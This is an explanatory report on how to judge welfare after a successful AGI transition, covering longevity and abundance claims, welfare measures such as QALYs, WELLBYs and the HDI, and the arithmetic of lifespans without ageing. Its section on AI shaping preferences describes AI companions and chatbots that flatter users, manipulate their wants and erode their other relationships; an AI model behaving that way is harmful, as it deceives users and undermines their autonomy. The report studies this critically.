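# Judging how good life would be after a successful AGI transition: long lives, abundance and the welfare benchmarks for them

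## What a good transition is said to bring, and what has to be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Most discussion of their arrival is about what could go wrong. A smaller literature, drawn from welfare economics, moral philosophy and research on happiness, covers how good people's lives would be if the transition succeeded and no catastrophe followed, and what those lives should be compared with.

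Optimists about a successful AGI transition promise that people now alive would stop ageing, have far more than they need, and no longer have to work. The heads of the large AI companies repeated versions of these promises through 2026, mostly in terms too vague to judge carefully.

### An end to ageing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted in a video for investors released on 10 November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The same article reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of cures for all diseases within ten years, and that Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has said that everyone could eventually get the medical care that a US president gets.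 Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, had already sketched a world in which everything goes right with powerful AI, though he called the sketch guesswork. He was also more careful when Anthropic's shares began trading, nine days after the video. He spoke of compressing a century of medical progress into a decade, but conceded that results are early and that clinical trials take time, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

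None of these statements quite promises an end to ageing. A person cured of every disease on Amodei's list would still age and eventually die of something else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) goes further and expects superintelligence to develop rejuvenation therapies that restore the old and sick to youthful vigour. Anyone estimating the value of "the medical benefits of AGI" has to decide whether that means curing diseases or reversing ageing, because the two differ by centuries of life per person.

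Drug makers doubt even the smaller claim. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quotes Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, who thinks it unlikely and points to randomised trials in humans as the slowest step. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was ruder about the timelines and said that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* adds that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market. Amodei himself had in August called "AI will cure cancer" a cliché that most people find deceptive. Both sides have a commercial interest (Amodei was selling shares), so the argument about trials deserves more weight than anyone's tone. OpenAI puts the average clinical trial at nearly 7.5 years. At that pace, a cure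 would have to enter human testing in the next two and a half years to arrive within a decade (own arithmetic). Meeting Amodei's date would therefore require much faster trials as well as much faster discovery.

As of late 2026, nobody has shown that any treatment slows ageing in humans. Hindustan Times' *The evolving science around longevity, and its unknowns* names rapamycin, semaglutide, rentosertib and the supplement NMN as four leading candidates. No large trial has shown that any of them affects ageing.

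The year's most publicised result came from rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with generative AI to treat a scarring disease of the lungs. In September the company published a secondary analysis of an earlier trial. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, it measured proteins in the blood of 42 of the trial's 71 patients and fed the readings into six "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate a person's age from a sample. Among patients on the highest dose, predicted age fell by about three years within four weeks.

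That result is weaker than it sounds. According to Hindustan Times, researchers trained four of the six clocks to estimate a donor's age and the other two to predict who would later fall ill or die early. The first four showed younger blood, but the two risk clocks showed no real change. In a New York Times report, carried in Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*, all six clocks fell. The two accounts could both be right if the drop on two of the clocks was too small to distinguish from chance. The patients were also ill, and the trial team says it cannot separate slower ageing from a lung that was getting better. The next trial will not settle the matter either, because it tests the drug only against lung disease. International Business Times Australia's *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* describes it as a late-stage study of about 320 patients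 in China.

A more radical approach, partial reprogramming, switches on a few genes to reset old cells to a younger state. Life Biosciences (2026) released the first human data in October, from three people with glaucoma who each received one injection in the eye. None had serious side effects after 56 days, and two had better visual-field scores. The study is a safety trial in a single organ, and The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss* gives May 2027 as its expected completion date.

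This proof is lacking partly because lifespan is hard to test in people. Rapamycin lengthens life in mice even when treatment starts late, which researchers can measure by waiting for the mice to die. Human trials cannot use death as their main endpoint, according to the commentary *Healthy life extension*, so they use substitutes such as frailty or the onset of several diseases at once. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a 2026 review, warns against equating a changed biomarker with a longer healthy life. The evidence so far leaves open whether ageing can be stopped, and it does not support claims that the work is nearly done.

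### Abundance, and no need to work

Musk makes the largest economic claims. At a White House event in September 2026, he predicted that superintelligence and humanoid robots will raise living standards worldwide (Hilotin, *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an ‘age of abundance’ for everyone*). Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich*, reports his forecast of universal high incomes, with a warning that the transition and the fair sharing of the gains remain uncertain. Musk has also said that money will be irrelevant by 2036. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, thinks it will still matter in ten years (International Business Times UK, *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia*, 2026).

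Economists take the possibility of abundance seriously but are more cautious about when it will arrive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even through electrification and the arrival of the computer. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up, but expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still cannot do, to delay the large gains. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The forecast of abundance therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, but so far growth has not departed from its long-run trend in a way that would confirm it.

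The promise about work is the least settled of the three, partly because its advocates are inconsistent. At the White House Musk said that AI would transform jobs without destroying them and would raise demand for human labour, which is hard to reconcile with a future in which nobody needs a job. The two are compatible only if work becomes optional, which requires both that machines do the work and that people who do none of it receive an income. Without that income, the result is mass unemployment. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in her survey *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, regards this as perhaps mainly a problem of distribution, since a growing share of income could go to whoever owns the AI. She also warns that the gains could take decades to reach workers. Between 1760 and 1840 British output per head rose while real wages hardly moved, and the typical person born at the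 start of that period finished their working life before the gains arrived. People now alive could likewise live through a successful transition and see little of the benefit.

### Indefinite lifespan and post-scarcity

An *indefinite lifespan* is a life with no death from ageing. Unlike immortality, it can still end by accident, violence or choice, so people would still lose friends. By Bostrom's figures, healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.05 to 0.08% a year, mostly from external causes. If this yearly chance of dying, the *mortality hazard*, stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m years. Life expectancy would therefore be about 1,400 years if medicine held everyone's hazard at about 0.07% permanently. Individual lifespans would vary widely. About 7% of people would die within a century, half within a thousand years, and all but about one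 in a thousand within ten thousand (own arithmetic).

*Post-scarcity* is a condition in which most goods and services cost so little that nobody lacks them, though some things stay scarce. Musk promised something closer to unlimited goods in 2023 when he said, as Stevenson quotes him, that everyone could have whatever goods and services they want. No amount of production can deliver that. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that positional goods, which people value for being more or better than what others have, stay zero-sum under abundance, because only one household can own the best house on the bay. Some other goods cannot be divided or copied, such as a holy site that two groups claim. Altman's remark about money is therefore compatible with post-scarcity. As long as anything worth having stays scarce, people will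 need some way to decide who gets it, such as prices.

### Four questions inside one

"How good would it be?" combines four questions, each comparing the outcome with a different *welfare benchmark*. A welfare benchmark is a reference point or scale for judging how good an outcome is for those who live in it.

1. Is it better than the *baseline*, that is, than what would have happened without AGI?

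2. Does everyone reach a decent minimum? The benchmark is a floor, and an average cannot answer the question.

3. How close does it come to the best attainable? The benchmark is the top of a scale, the best future that people could realistically have reached.

4. Was it worth the risk taken to get there? The benchmark is the gamble as it looked beforehand, including the chance of disaster.

The same outcome can easily pass one test and fail another. In an invented case, average income rises tenfold and nine people in ten stop ageing, while the tenth cannot get the treatment and lives about as long as she would have anyway. This is a huge improvement on the baseline, and nobody need be worse off. It fails the second test if a decent minimum includes treatment that nearly everyone else has. It also does poorly on the third, since a society that rich could presumably have treated her too. The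 fourth test cannot be applied, because the description does not include the odds that people accepted on the way.

In much of the public argument, people are answering different questions on this list. Amodei's predictions about disease bear on the first, and Stevenson's worry about ownership mostly on the second. *Mapping Positive Visions* addresses the third when it argues that a world could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible. Bostrom addresses the fourth when he likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A remark Altman made in November 2026 bears on all four questions. He said that if curing cancer means losing "all agency and control and voice", that is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. A list of benefits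 can't settle any of these questions until somebody has said what counts as a benefit and what has to be given up for it.

### Why the baseline is not the present

Comparing a post-AGI world with today's credits AGI with progress that would have happened without it. At 2% growth a year, income per person more than doubles in 40 years. So if an AGI economy made people ten times richer in 40 years than they are now, they would be only about four and a half times richer than they would have been without AGI (own arithmetic).

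An error in the baseline for lifespan matters more when the expected gain from AGI is smaller. Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life of people now alive and compares it with his 1,400 years with AGI. If ordinary medicine would have added ten years anyway, the gain from AGI shrinks from 1,360 years to 1,350, which hardly matters. But he also considers a modest case in which AGI doesn't affect ageing and people get only 60 years instead of 40. In that case, the same ten years would cut the gain in half, from 20 years to 10 (own arithmetic).

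Progress without AGI is considerable but may be slowing. OpenAI cites a rise of more than 30 years in global life expectancy, but also drug development costs that double roughly every nine years. This baseline also includes the benefits of less advanced AI. Insilico designed rentosertib with systems far short of AGI, so if the drug works, its benefits would come with or without AGI.

The baseline is not safe either. Bostrom notes that some 170,000 people die every day, and he expects the danger from powerful technologies other than AI to grow. A baseline can therefore be better or worse than the present. Nobody will ever observe it, so an estimate should be a range. One also has to say whether "without AGI" means never or later, since a world that waits 20 years and then builds AGI more safely is a much stronger alternative than one that never builds it.

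### Better for whom

All four questions leave open whose welfare counts. On the *person-affecting view*, only effects on people who exist, or will exist in any case, matter. Bostrom's paper adopts this view, which makes individual deaths the central concern. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay (own arithmetic), and each would lose whatever a successful transition would have given them. Human extinction is terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive. The absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss, because people who are never born don't suffer it.

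The *impersonal view* also counts the welfare of people who might come to exist. Extinction then means the loss of every life that could have followed, possibly vastly more than the eight billion or so now alive, so lowering its probability even slightly can outweigh enormous benefits to the present generation. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003, showing that very long delays in technological development can in theory be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so its case for moving fairly quickly applies only for readers who take the person-affecting view. A thousand splendid years for everyone now living would be nearly all of the possible good on that view, but might be a small part of it on the impersonal view.

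## Choosing a measure of welfare

People who agree on whose welfare counts and on every fact about a post-AGI world can still disagree about how good that world is, because they have different ideas of what makes a life go well. Each of the measures that economists, health services and psychologists use is based on one of these ideas. The choice of measure often matters little for ordinary policies, since health, income and satisfaction tend to rise together. They might not after AGI, and the designers of these measures had in mind lives of under a century.

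### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of welfare. According to *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering. On the *desire account*, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. On the *objective list account*, some things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and freedom, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

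Each account has a well-known difficulty. Against hedonism, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 a machine that gives people any experience they like while their bodies float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels, although a hedonist can reply that they are only attached to the life they have. Desire accounts face the problem that desires can rest on false beliefs. For list accounts, someone has to choose the goods on the list, and others may not share that person's idea of a good life.

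The same future can be good on one account of welfare and bad on another. Suppose a woman lives for centuries with an AI companion that has gradually taught her to want nothing else. She is content and has what she wants, so her life is excellent according to hedonism and the simplest desire account, but poor according to any objective list that includes friendship with other people.

Reports of mood are closest to hedonism. Economists' measures, which start from what people choose and pay for, are closest to the desire account, and the Human Development Index is closest to an objective-list account. Life satisfaction is harder to place, but it probably belongs nearest the desire account, because people tend to judge it by comparing what they have with what they want.

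Psychologists divide self-reports in a similar way. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, distinguishes *affective* well-being (how people feel), *evaluative* well-being (how they judge their lives overall) and *eudaimonic* well-being (whether they find purpose, autonomy and growth). After people lose a job, their daily mood often holds steady while their life satisfaction drops, so a future without work could look harmless or harmful depending on whether a survey asks about mood or life satisfaction.

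### Years multiplied by quality

A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight that is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. One way to find the weights is to ask people how many healthy years they would accept in place of ten years with an illness. If the answer is eight, the weight is 0.8. The measure has no cap on the number of years, so 1,360 added years in full health come to 1,360 QALYs.

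Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) weight each year only by health, so a healthy year counts as 1 whether a person spends it in prison or free. That is acceptable for comparing medical treatments, but if AGI cured nearly every disease, the measure would miss most of the differences between good and mediocre futures.

A *WELLBY* is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Someone who answers 7 every year for 40 years has 280 WELLBYs. The measure is broader than a QALY, because people can take their friendships, freedom and work into account when they answer. But they can only judge what they know about. A person whose satisfaction rests on an AI's flattery, or on false beliefs about who runs the country, adds as many WELLBYs as anyone else who gives the same score.

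### Feelings and meaning

To measure affect, researchers ask people how they feel now or felt recently. In the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. Researchers can then average the ratings, weighted by the length of each episode. This avoids asking people to judge their whole lives, but it also means that a drug or chatbot that improved everyone's mood would count as a complete success, whatever happened to the rest of their lives.

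Eudaimonic questionnaires cover purpose, autonomy, self-acceptance and personal growth. They would pick up some losses that mood ratings miss, such as the loss of a sense of purpose in a comfortable life. But they favour one ideal of living, so someone who happily spends a century fishing and seeing friends, with no interest in growth, might get a low score without being badly off.

### Lists of goods

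The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, combines health, education and income. According to the *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), UNDP scores each indicator from 0 to 1 between a minimum and a maximum, which it calls goalposts. The goalposts are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and $100 and $75,000 for national income per person (in 2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices). The education score is the average of a score for the schooling that children can expect (up to 18 years) and a score for the schooling that adults have had (up to 15). The income score uses the logarithm of income, since an extra dollar matters less to the rich. The HDI is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

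India's figures in the latest edition show how this works. Jagran Josh's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 actual years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. With the 2025 goalposts the scores are:

- health: (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808
- education: the average of 13/18 and 7.3/15 = 0.604
- income: (ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701

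The cube root of their product is 0.699 (own arithmetic). The published value is 0.700, so the goalposts have probably not changed since 2025.

The Human Development Index (HDI) includes years of schooling, which would be a poor guide to what people can do once machines outperform any graduate. It also has no component for political freedom or control over one's life. If people gave up all their agency in exchange for cures, as in the bargain Altman called a terrible sales pitch, the HDI would go up because they would live longer.

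The economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach* is meant to cover such losses. It judges a life by what the person is able to do and be, whether or not they do it. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. After AGI, someone who chose to stop working would likewise differ from someone whom nobody would hire. UNDP describes each component of the HDI as a proxy for capabilities, though these proxies are rough. A fuller measure would need data on options that people never took and an agreed way of weighting those options.

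Flourishing surveys ask people about several goods directly. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) builds on a version by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele with six domains: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial security. The first five are ends in themselves, and financial security is a means to them. That division suits a rich future, because money stops adding anything once it has secured the other five. However, most of the answers are still self-reports, with the usual weaknesses.

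### Consumption as the common unit

Economists often use *consumption-equivalent welfare*, the factor by which someone's present consumption would have to be multiplied to make them as well off as in the alternative scenario. It puts longer lives and higher incomes in one unit, which neither the QALY nor the HDI does satisfactorily.

The calculation requires a value for a year of life and a rule for how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Suppose that a year at today's consumption is worth 5 units and that this value rises with the logarithm of consumption. Sixty years at today's consumption are then worth 300 units. To reach 300 in only 40 years, a person would need 7.5 units a year, which takes about 12 times today's consumption. For those 40 years to match 1,400 years at today's consumption, the multiple would have to be a 74-digit number (own arithmetic,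 ignoring discounting).

If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, there may be no finite consumption-equivalent for a very long life. Suppose a year is worth 5 units today but can never be worth more than 6, however much people consume. Forty years are then worth at most 240 units, so no amount of consumption could make up for the missing 20 years, let alone 1,360 (own arithmetic). Whether a finite figure exists therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how much people would benefit from enormous wealth. The measure also leaves out anything people can't buy, and counts whatever they do buy as good for them.

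### Where the scales stop

The Human Development Index (HDI) caps life expectancy at 85 years and income per person at $75,000, so a country gets no extra credit for a life expectancy of 1,400 years or an income of $750,000. UNDP lists nine countries above the income cap in 2023, and Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino had passed 85 years. Iceland leads the 2026 table with 0.975 out of a maximum of 1, according to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026), so no transition could raise its score by more than 2.6%.

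The table compares four measures on one invented case, using this report's own arithmetic. A person with 40 healthy years left at a satisfaction of 7 instead gets 1,400 healthy years at 10, and their country's HDI rises from Iceland's level to the maximum.

| Measure | Without AGI | With AGI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI of the country | 0.975 | 1 | up 2.6% |
| Average life satisfaction | 7 | 10 | up 43% |
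| QALYs per person | 40 | 1,400 | 35 times |
| WELLBYs per person, counted from 0 | 280 | 14,000 | 50 times |

The HDI and average satisfaction describe a population at one time, so longer lives barely change them. QALYs and WELLBYs add up over a life, so longer lives raise them far more than any other improvement does. An analyst with accurate facts could therefore make the same future look like a minor improvement or a fiftyfold one, depending on the measure chosen.

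Removing the HDI's limits would not fix it. If the goalposts stayed as reference points but scores were uncapped, a life expectancy of 1,400 years and an income of $750,000 per person would give a score of about 3.1. The longer life alone would raise the index by 177%, and the tenfold rise in income alone by 10% (own arithmetic). These proportions are an accident of the formula, which nobody chose for weighing centuries of life against income.

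UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI can fall when most people live longer and no one's life gets shorter. It lowers each score according to how unequally people share the good in question, which cuts India's HDI from 0.700 to 0.490. A world where everyone lives to 85 and all other scores are perfect gets a 1. If nine people in ten instead live 1,400 years and the tenth still lives to 85, the health score can't rise because it is already at its maximum, but the inequality penalty applies in full and the index falls to about 0.94 (own arithmetic). Egalitarians might well dislike the new world, but the index penalizes its inequality without giving any credit for the 1,315 years that most people gained.

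The HDI is still useful for judging whether everyone reaches a decent minimum. South Sudan scores 0.410, far enough below the maximum of 1 for the index to show whether the benefits of AGI reach people there. The HDI also helps set a baseline for how much life would improve without AGI. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the global HDI at only 0.001 in 2025, against about 0.005 a year before 2020, so the world without AGI may improve more slowly than past progress suggests.

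### What a seven means

Life satisfaction also has a less visible limit, because people may change what they mean by a given score. Chan and colleagues describe evaluative well-being as comparing a person's circumstances with their own standards. If the standards rise with the circumstances, the score stays the same. Suppose life becomes three times as good, and so does the best life anyone can imagine. A person who was at 7 out of 10 is now at 21 out of 30, and still answers 7 (own arithmetic).

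Some evidence suggests that the standards people use to judge their lives can change. According to research reviewed by Chan and colleagues, unemployed people's well-being can rise when they reach retirement age, even though their income and routine stay the same. The main difference is that nobody expects them to have a job any more. This is good evidence that social norms affect how people rate their well-being, but we can infer little from it about how far their standards would shift over decades of rapid improvement.

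The evidence on income is more ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues cite work by Richard Easterlin, and by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, for the finding that extra income adds less and less to subjective well-being beyond a moderate level. This may be because the extra money does little good, because people benefit at first and then get used to it, or because they are permanently better off but rate their lives more strictly. A flat score hides a lasting gain only in the third case.

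One way to check whether people's use of the scale has changed is to ask them to rate both their present life and an earlier year. If someone who rated their life 7 in that earlier year and 7 today now gives the earlier year a 5, their scale has probably moved, although faulty memory could produce the same result. For a forecast, it is safest to say whose standards the number uses. "A 9 by the standards of people in 2026" is a clearer and bolder claim than "a 9".

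### The neutral level

WELLBYs also need a zero point, called the *neutral level*, which is the level of welfare at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than not being alive. The neutral level matters when a policy adds years of life, but most policy appraisals can ignore it because it cancels out when the same people live for the same time. For example, raising one person's satisfaction from 6 to 7 for ten years gains ten WELLBYs wherever the neutral level lies.

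Take Bostrom's 1,360 added years, at a satisfaction of 7 throughout (own arithmetic):

| Neutral level | Value of each added year | Total gain in WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9,520 |
| 2 | 5 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 2 | 2,720 |

The choice of neutral level can also reverse a ranking. If neutral is 0, living 100 more years at a satisfaction of 6 is worth more than living 60 more years at 9, by 600 to 540. If neutral is 2, the 60 years are worth more, by 420 to 400. The two are equal when neutral is 1.5 (own arithmetic). A higher neutral level favours improving lives over lengthening them, so it affects which AGI benefits look more important.

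There is little evidence on where people place the neutral point, above which a life is better than none, because researchers have seldom asked directly. The small surveys that have asked tend to get average answers of roughly 0 to 2 out of 10. These answers are hard to interpret. Fear of death or religious belief may lead people to say that almost any life is better than none, and a life at 1 out of 10 is hard to imagine for someone who has never been close to it.

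A neutral level of 2 is a reasonable central assumption, with 0 and 5 as the ends of the range, and conclusions that hold only at one end are suspect. The argument for 5 is that satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at the midpoint of the scale. But with a neutral level of 5, someone who answers 4 would lose 1,360 WELLBYs by living 1,360 years longer. The average answer in some of the poorest countries is also below 5, and it is hard to believe that most people there would be better off not existing.

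### When AI shapes what people want

Measures based on choice assume that people's preferences exist before anyone tries to satisfy them. Keyun Ruan of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) that AI weakens this assumption, because the same system can create wants and satisfy them. A platform may learn which moods keep people engaged and make it psychologically hard to leave. An AI assistant may carry out its owner's stated goal while slowly reducing her ability to change it. The more a system has shaped people's preferences, the weaker the evidence that satisfying them improves people's lives.

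In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), which Ruan and colleagues describe, participants used chatbots that flattered them to different degrees. Those with the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with in-person company and more likely to return to the chatbot. The more flattering chatbots would rate higher on a welfare measure based on choices, even though their users' growing demand for them may partly reflect the harm they did to those users' other relationships.

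A defender of the desire account can reply that parents, friends and advertisers shape preferences too, and that nobody dismisses a love of music because a teacher instilled it. Ruan would judge a preference by the conditions under which it formed. People should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, and be able to revise their aims. That seems right, and it explains what is wrong with the companion who taught a woman to want nothing else. But the test will be harder to apply to systems persuasive enough to produce both a desire and the person's endorsement of it. People's approval of their own preferences would then prove little, and an assessor would need evidence that does not depend on what they say, such as their health, how they spend their time and whether they still see other people.

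### Can the new proposals be applied yet?

Ruan's own proposal, Flourishing Value Theory, defines value as the difference something makes to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with a credible baseline. It covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and it gives weight to who benefits. Its most distinctive feature is a set of minimum thresholds, or floors, below which gains elsewhere cannot simply make up for losses. Ruan names four kinds:

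- basic flourishing, including health, material security and protection from severe isolation
- agency, including freedom from manipulation and the ability to leave or appeal to a human
- distribution, so that small gains to many people cannot cancel severe harm to a minority
- planetary limits

Ruan illustrates the theory with two firms that use identical AI to halve the human hours needed for each unit of output. Both become more profitable, so they rank about equally on ordinary accounts. One dismisses its workers quickly and passes most of the gains to shareholders, while the other shares profits and shortens the working week. The second firm ranks higher under the theory, and most people would prefer it too, but the example is built to make the choice easy.

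The floors are harder to apply to the imagined society described earlier, in which nine people in ten stop ageing and the tenth cannot get the treatment. The tenth person has lost nothing compared with a world without AGI, so the distributional floor may not apply. Whether the basic floor applies depends on whether a decent minimum of health includes not ageing. Ruan gives no threshold for deciding this, and leaves formal equations and calibration for later. Ruan and colleagues give equations in a companion framework, but acknowledge that nobody has calibrated its weights or tested it in a field trial.

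A strict floor acts as an absolute veto, so a single person below it would outweigh any benefit to everyone else. Among eight billion people, someone will always be below it, and data won't solve this problem. Ruan allows steep penalties instead of vetoes, which is more sensible, but someone then has to choose how steep the penalties should be.

Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) starts from the First Welfare Theorem, a central result of economics. According to the theorem, competitive markets under certain conditions reach a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In Perrier's version, each person's welfare, W(x, r, s), depends on the goods they have (x), their rights over their own choices (r), and the institutions that govern matters such as manipulation and delegation to AI (s).

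The theorem then holds under seven conditions. Several are standard, such as the condition that nobody can influence prices on their own. Three matter most for AGI. AI assistants must either serve their owners' welfare or have the harm from their divergence fully accounted for. Nobody may manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation. Buyers must be able to verify what they are getting. The proof is by contradiction. If some other outcome were better for one person and worse for nobody, it would cost more at current prices than the economy can afford, so it is not available.

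Perrier shows which inference fails when the conditions don't hold. Services can be cheap while customers suffer real losses if the provider manipulates them, because no price reflects the damage. Under some technical assumptions, an assistant's owner loses at most twice the largest gap between the assistant's objective and her actual welfare. If the gap never exceeds 3 points, she loses at most 6 (own arithmetic).

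The theorem has serious limits as a way to score futures. Perrier offers it as a diagnostic and gives no method for measuring W, so the gap in that bound is unknown in practice. Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. The society that leaves one person in ten untreated could be Pareto efficient if treating them would make someone else worse off. The theorem also compares outcomes only under the same institutions, while much of what is at stake in an AGI transition is which institutions people end up with. In a companion paper on the Second Welfare Theorem, Perrier (2026) adds that people's preferences may shift so much with context that they define no stable ranking.

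*The Human Utility Factor* (2026), by the independent researcher Sivasathivel Kandasamy, proposes a measure that can at least be computed. It multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability, so a very low score on one drags down the total. In simulations, though, learning agents scored well with high automation and little redistribution, which defeated the measure's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separately enforced minimum. The framework also sets a minimum for employment, so a society that had happily given up work would presumably fail it.

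None of these proposals can yet replace the older measures, but they can correct them. WELLBYs are the most workable unit for comparing long lives, provided that the calculation states whose standards the scores use and tries several neutral levels. Even an enormous WELLBY total does not justify a high rating if a future does badly on the questions raised by Ruan's floors and Perrier's conditions: whether anyone falls below a stated minimum, whether people can refuse and leave, and whether the systems that serve them also shape what they want.

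## Calculating the value of a lifespan without ageing

QALYs and WELLBYs both start from a number of years, so valuing a very long life requires an estimate of its length. A short calculation gives the figure of 1,400 years for a life without ageing. Deciding what those years are worth is harder, and defensible choices give answers ranging from less than twice to 35 times the value of the 40 years the average person now has left.

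### Where 1,400 years comes from

With a constant mortality hazard m, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the area under that curve is the life expectancy, 1/m. Less formally, if one person dies each year in a town of 1,400 people and a newborn takes their place, there are 1,400 person-years of life for every death, so the average life lasts 1,400 years.

Bostrom's annual death risk of 0.07% gives a life expectancy of 1,429 years, which he rounds down to 1,400. The ends of his range, 0.05% and 0.08%, would give 2,000 and 1,250 years. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, half of people would die before about age 970, and a tenth would live past 3,200 (own arithmetic).

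The calculation assumes that people keep dying from what kills 20-year-olds today, mostly accidents, violence and suicide. Bostrom considers this conservative, because superintelligence could reduce those deaths too. The Illinois Department of Human Services' *Life Expectancy Table* puts the yearly death rate of ten-year-old boys at only 0.0089%, which would mean a life expectancy of about 11,000 years if the rate stayed the same throughout life. But the 1,400-year figure leaves out catastrophes that would kill everyone at once. An additional 0.1% chance of one each year would cut the figure to about 580 years (own arithmetic).

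Even ordinary life expectancy is a calculation of this kind. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies the death rates of a single year, 2017, to the rest of a person's life. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) explains that following real people until the last one dies takes so long that it is usually not feasible. The 1,400-year figure is therefore the life expectancy if today's death rates at age 20 lasted for millennia, and nobody can forecast whether they will.

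### Why halving every death rate adds only eight years

In reality, the death rate doubles roughly every eight years from about age 30. If medicine halved it at every age, people of 68 would die at the rate that people of 60 do now. Everyone would reach each level of risk eight years later, so life expectancy would rise by about eight years. Each further halving would add about another eight. Ten halvings would cut every death rate to about a thousandth of its present level but add only about 80 years, because the rate would still double every eight years or so as people aged (own arithmetic).

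Without ageing, the same medical achievement would be worth far more, and safer roads would do more for longevity than curing cancer would now. Halving a constant annual risk of death doubles life expectancy, so cutting it from 0.07% to 0.035% would add another 1,400 years.

Published life tables roughly support the eight-year rule. In the US table in *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death*, the yearly death rate rises from 7.5% at age 84 to 8.4% at 85, which implies doubling in about six years. An explanatory page called *The Life Table* gives a rate of 0.63% at age 50, which would have to double about every nine and a half years to reach 7.5% at 84. This second estimate is probably too long, because the 50-year-olds come from a population with higher mortality, where 1% of newborns die in their first year, compared with 0.6% in the US table.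 Halving every death rate in the US table would raise the share of people who reach 85 from 42% to 65% (own arithmetic).

The tables also show why it matters when ageing stops. Here is how long people could expect to live from then on if their death rate froze at its level for a given age (own arithmetic):

| Age at which the death rate freezes | Yearly death rate | Remaining life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
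| 10 (boys) | 0.0089% | 11,000 years |
| 20 | 0.07% | 1,400 years |
| 50 | 0.63% | 160 years |
| 84 | 7.5% | 13 years |

An 84-year-old in the US table can expect to live seven more years. A drug that stopped her ageing any further would raise that to about 13, and only treatments that made her body young again would raise it to 1,400. For people who are already old, "ending ageing" can therefore mean a few extra years or more than a thousand.

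### Who would live to benefit

*Longevity escape velocity* is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Suppose a woman of 60 has 25 years left. If progress adds three months a year, she has about 17 and a half years left at 70. If it adds a full year each year, she still has 25 left at 70, and again at 80. At 60, she therefore only needs treatments that keep her alive until better ones arrive, rather than a complete cure for ageing.

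If progress only kept pace with ageing, people would stay at the biological age they had reached. Someone who reached escape velocity at 50 could expect about 160 more years, as in the table above. Getting to 1,400 would require progress to outpace ageing for long enough to undo the ageing that had already happened.

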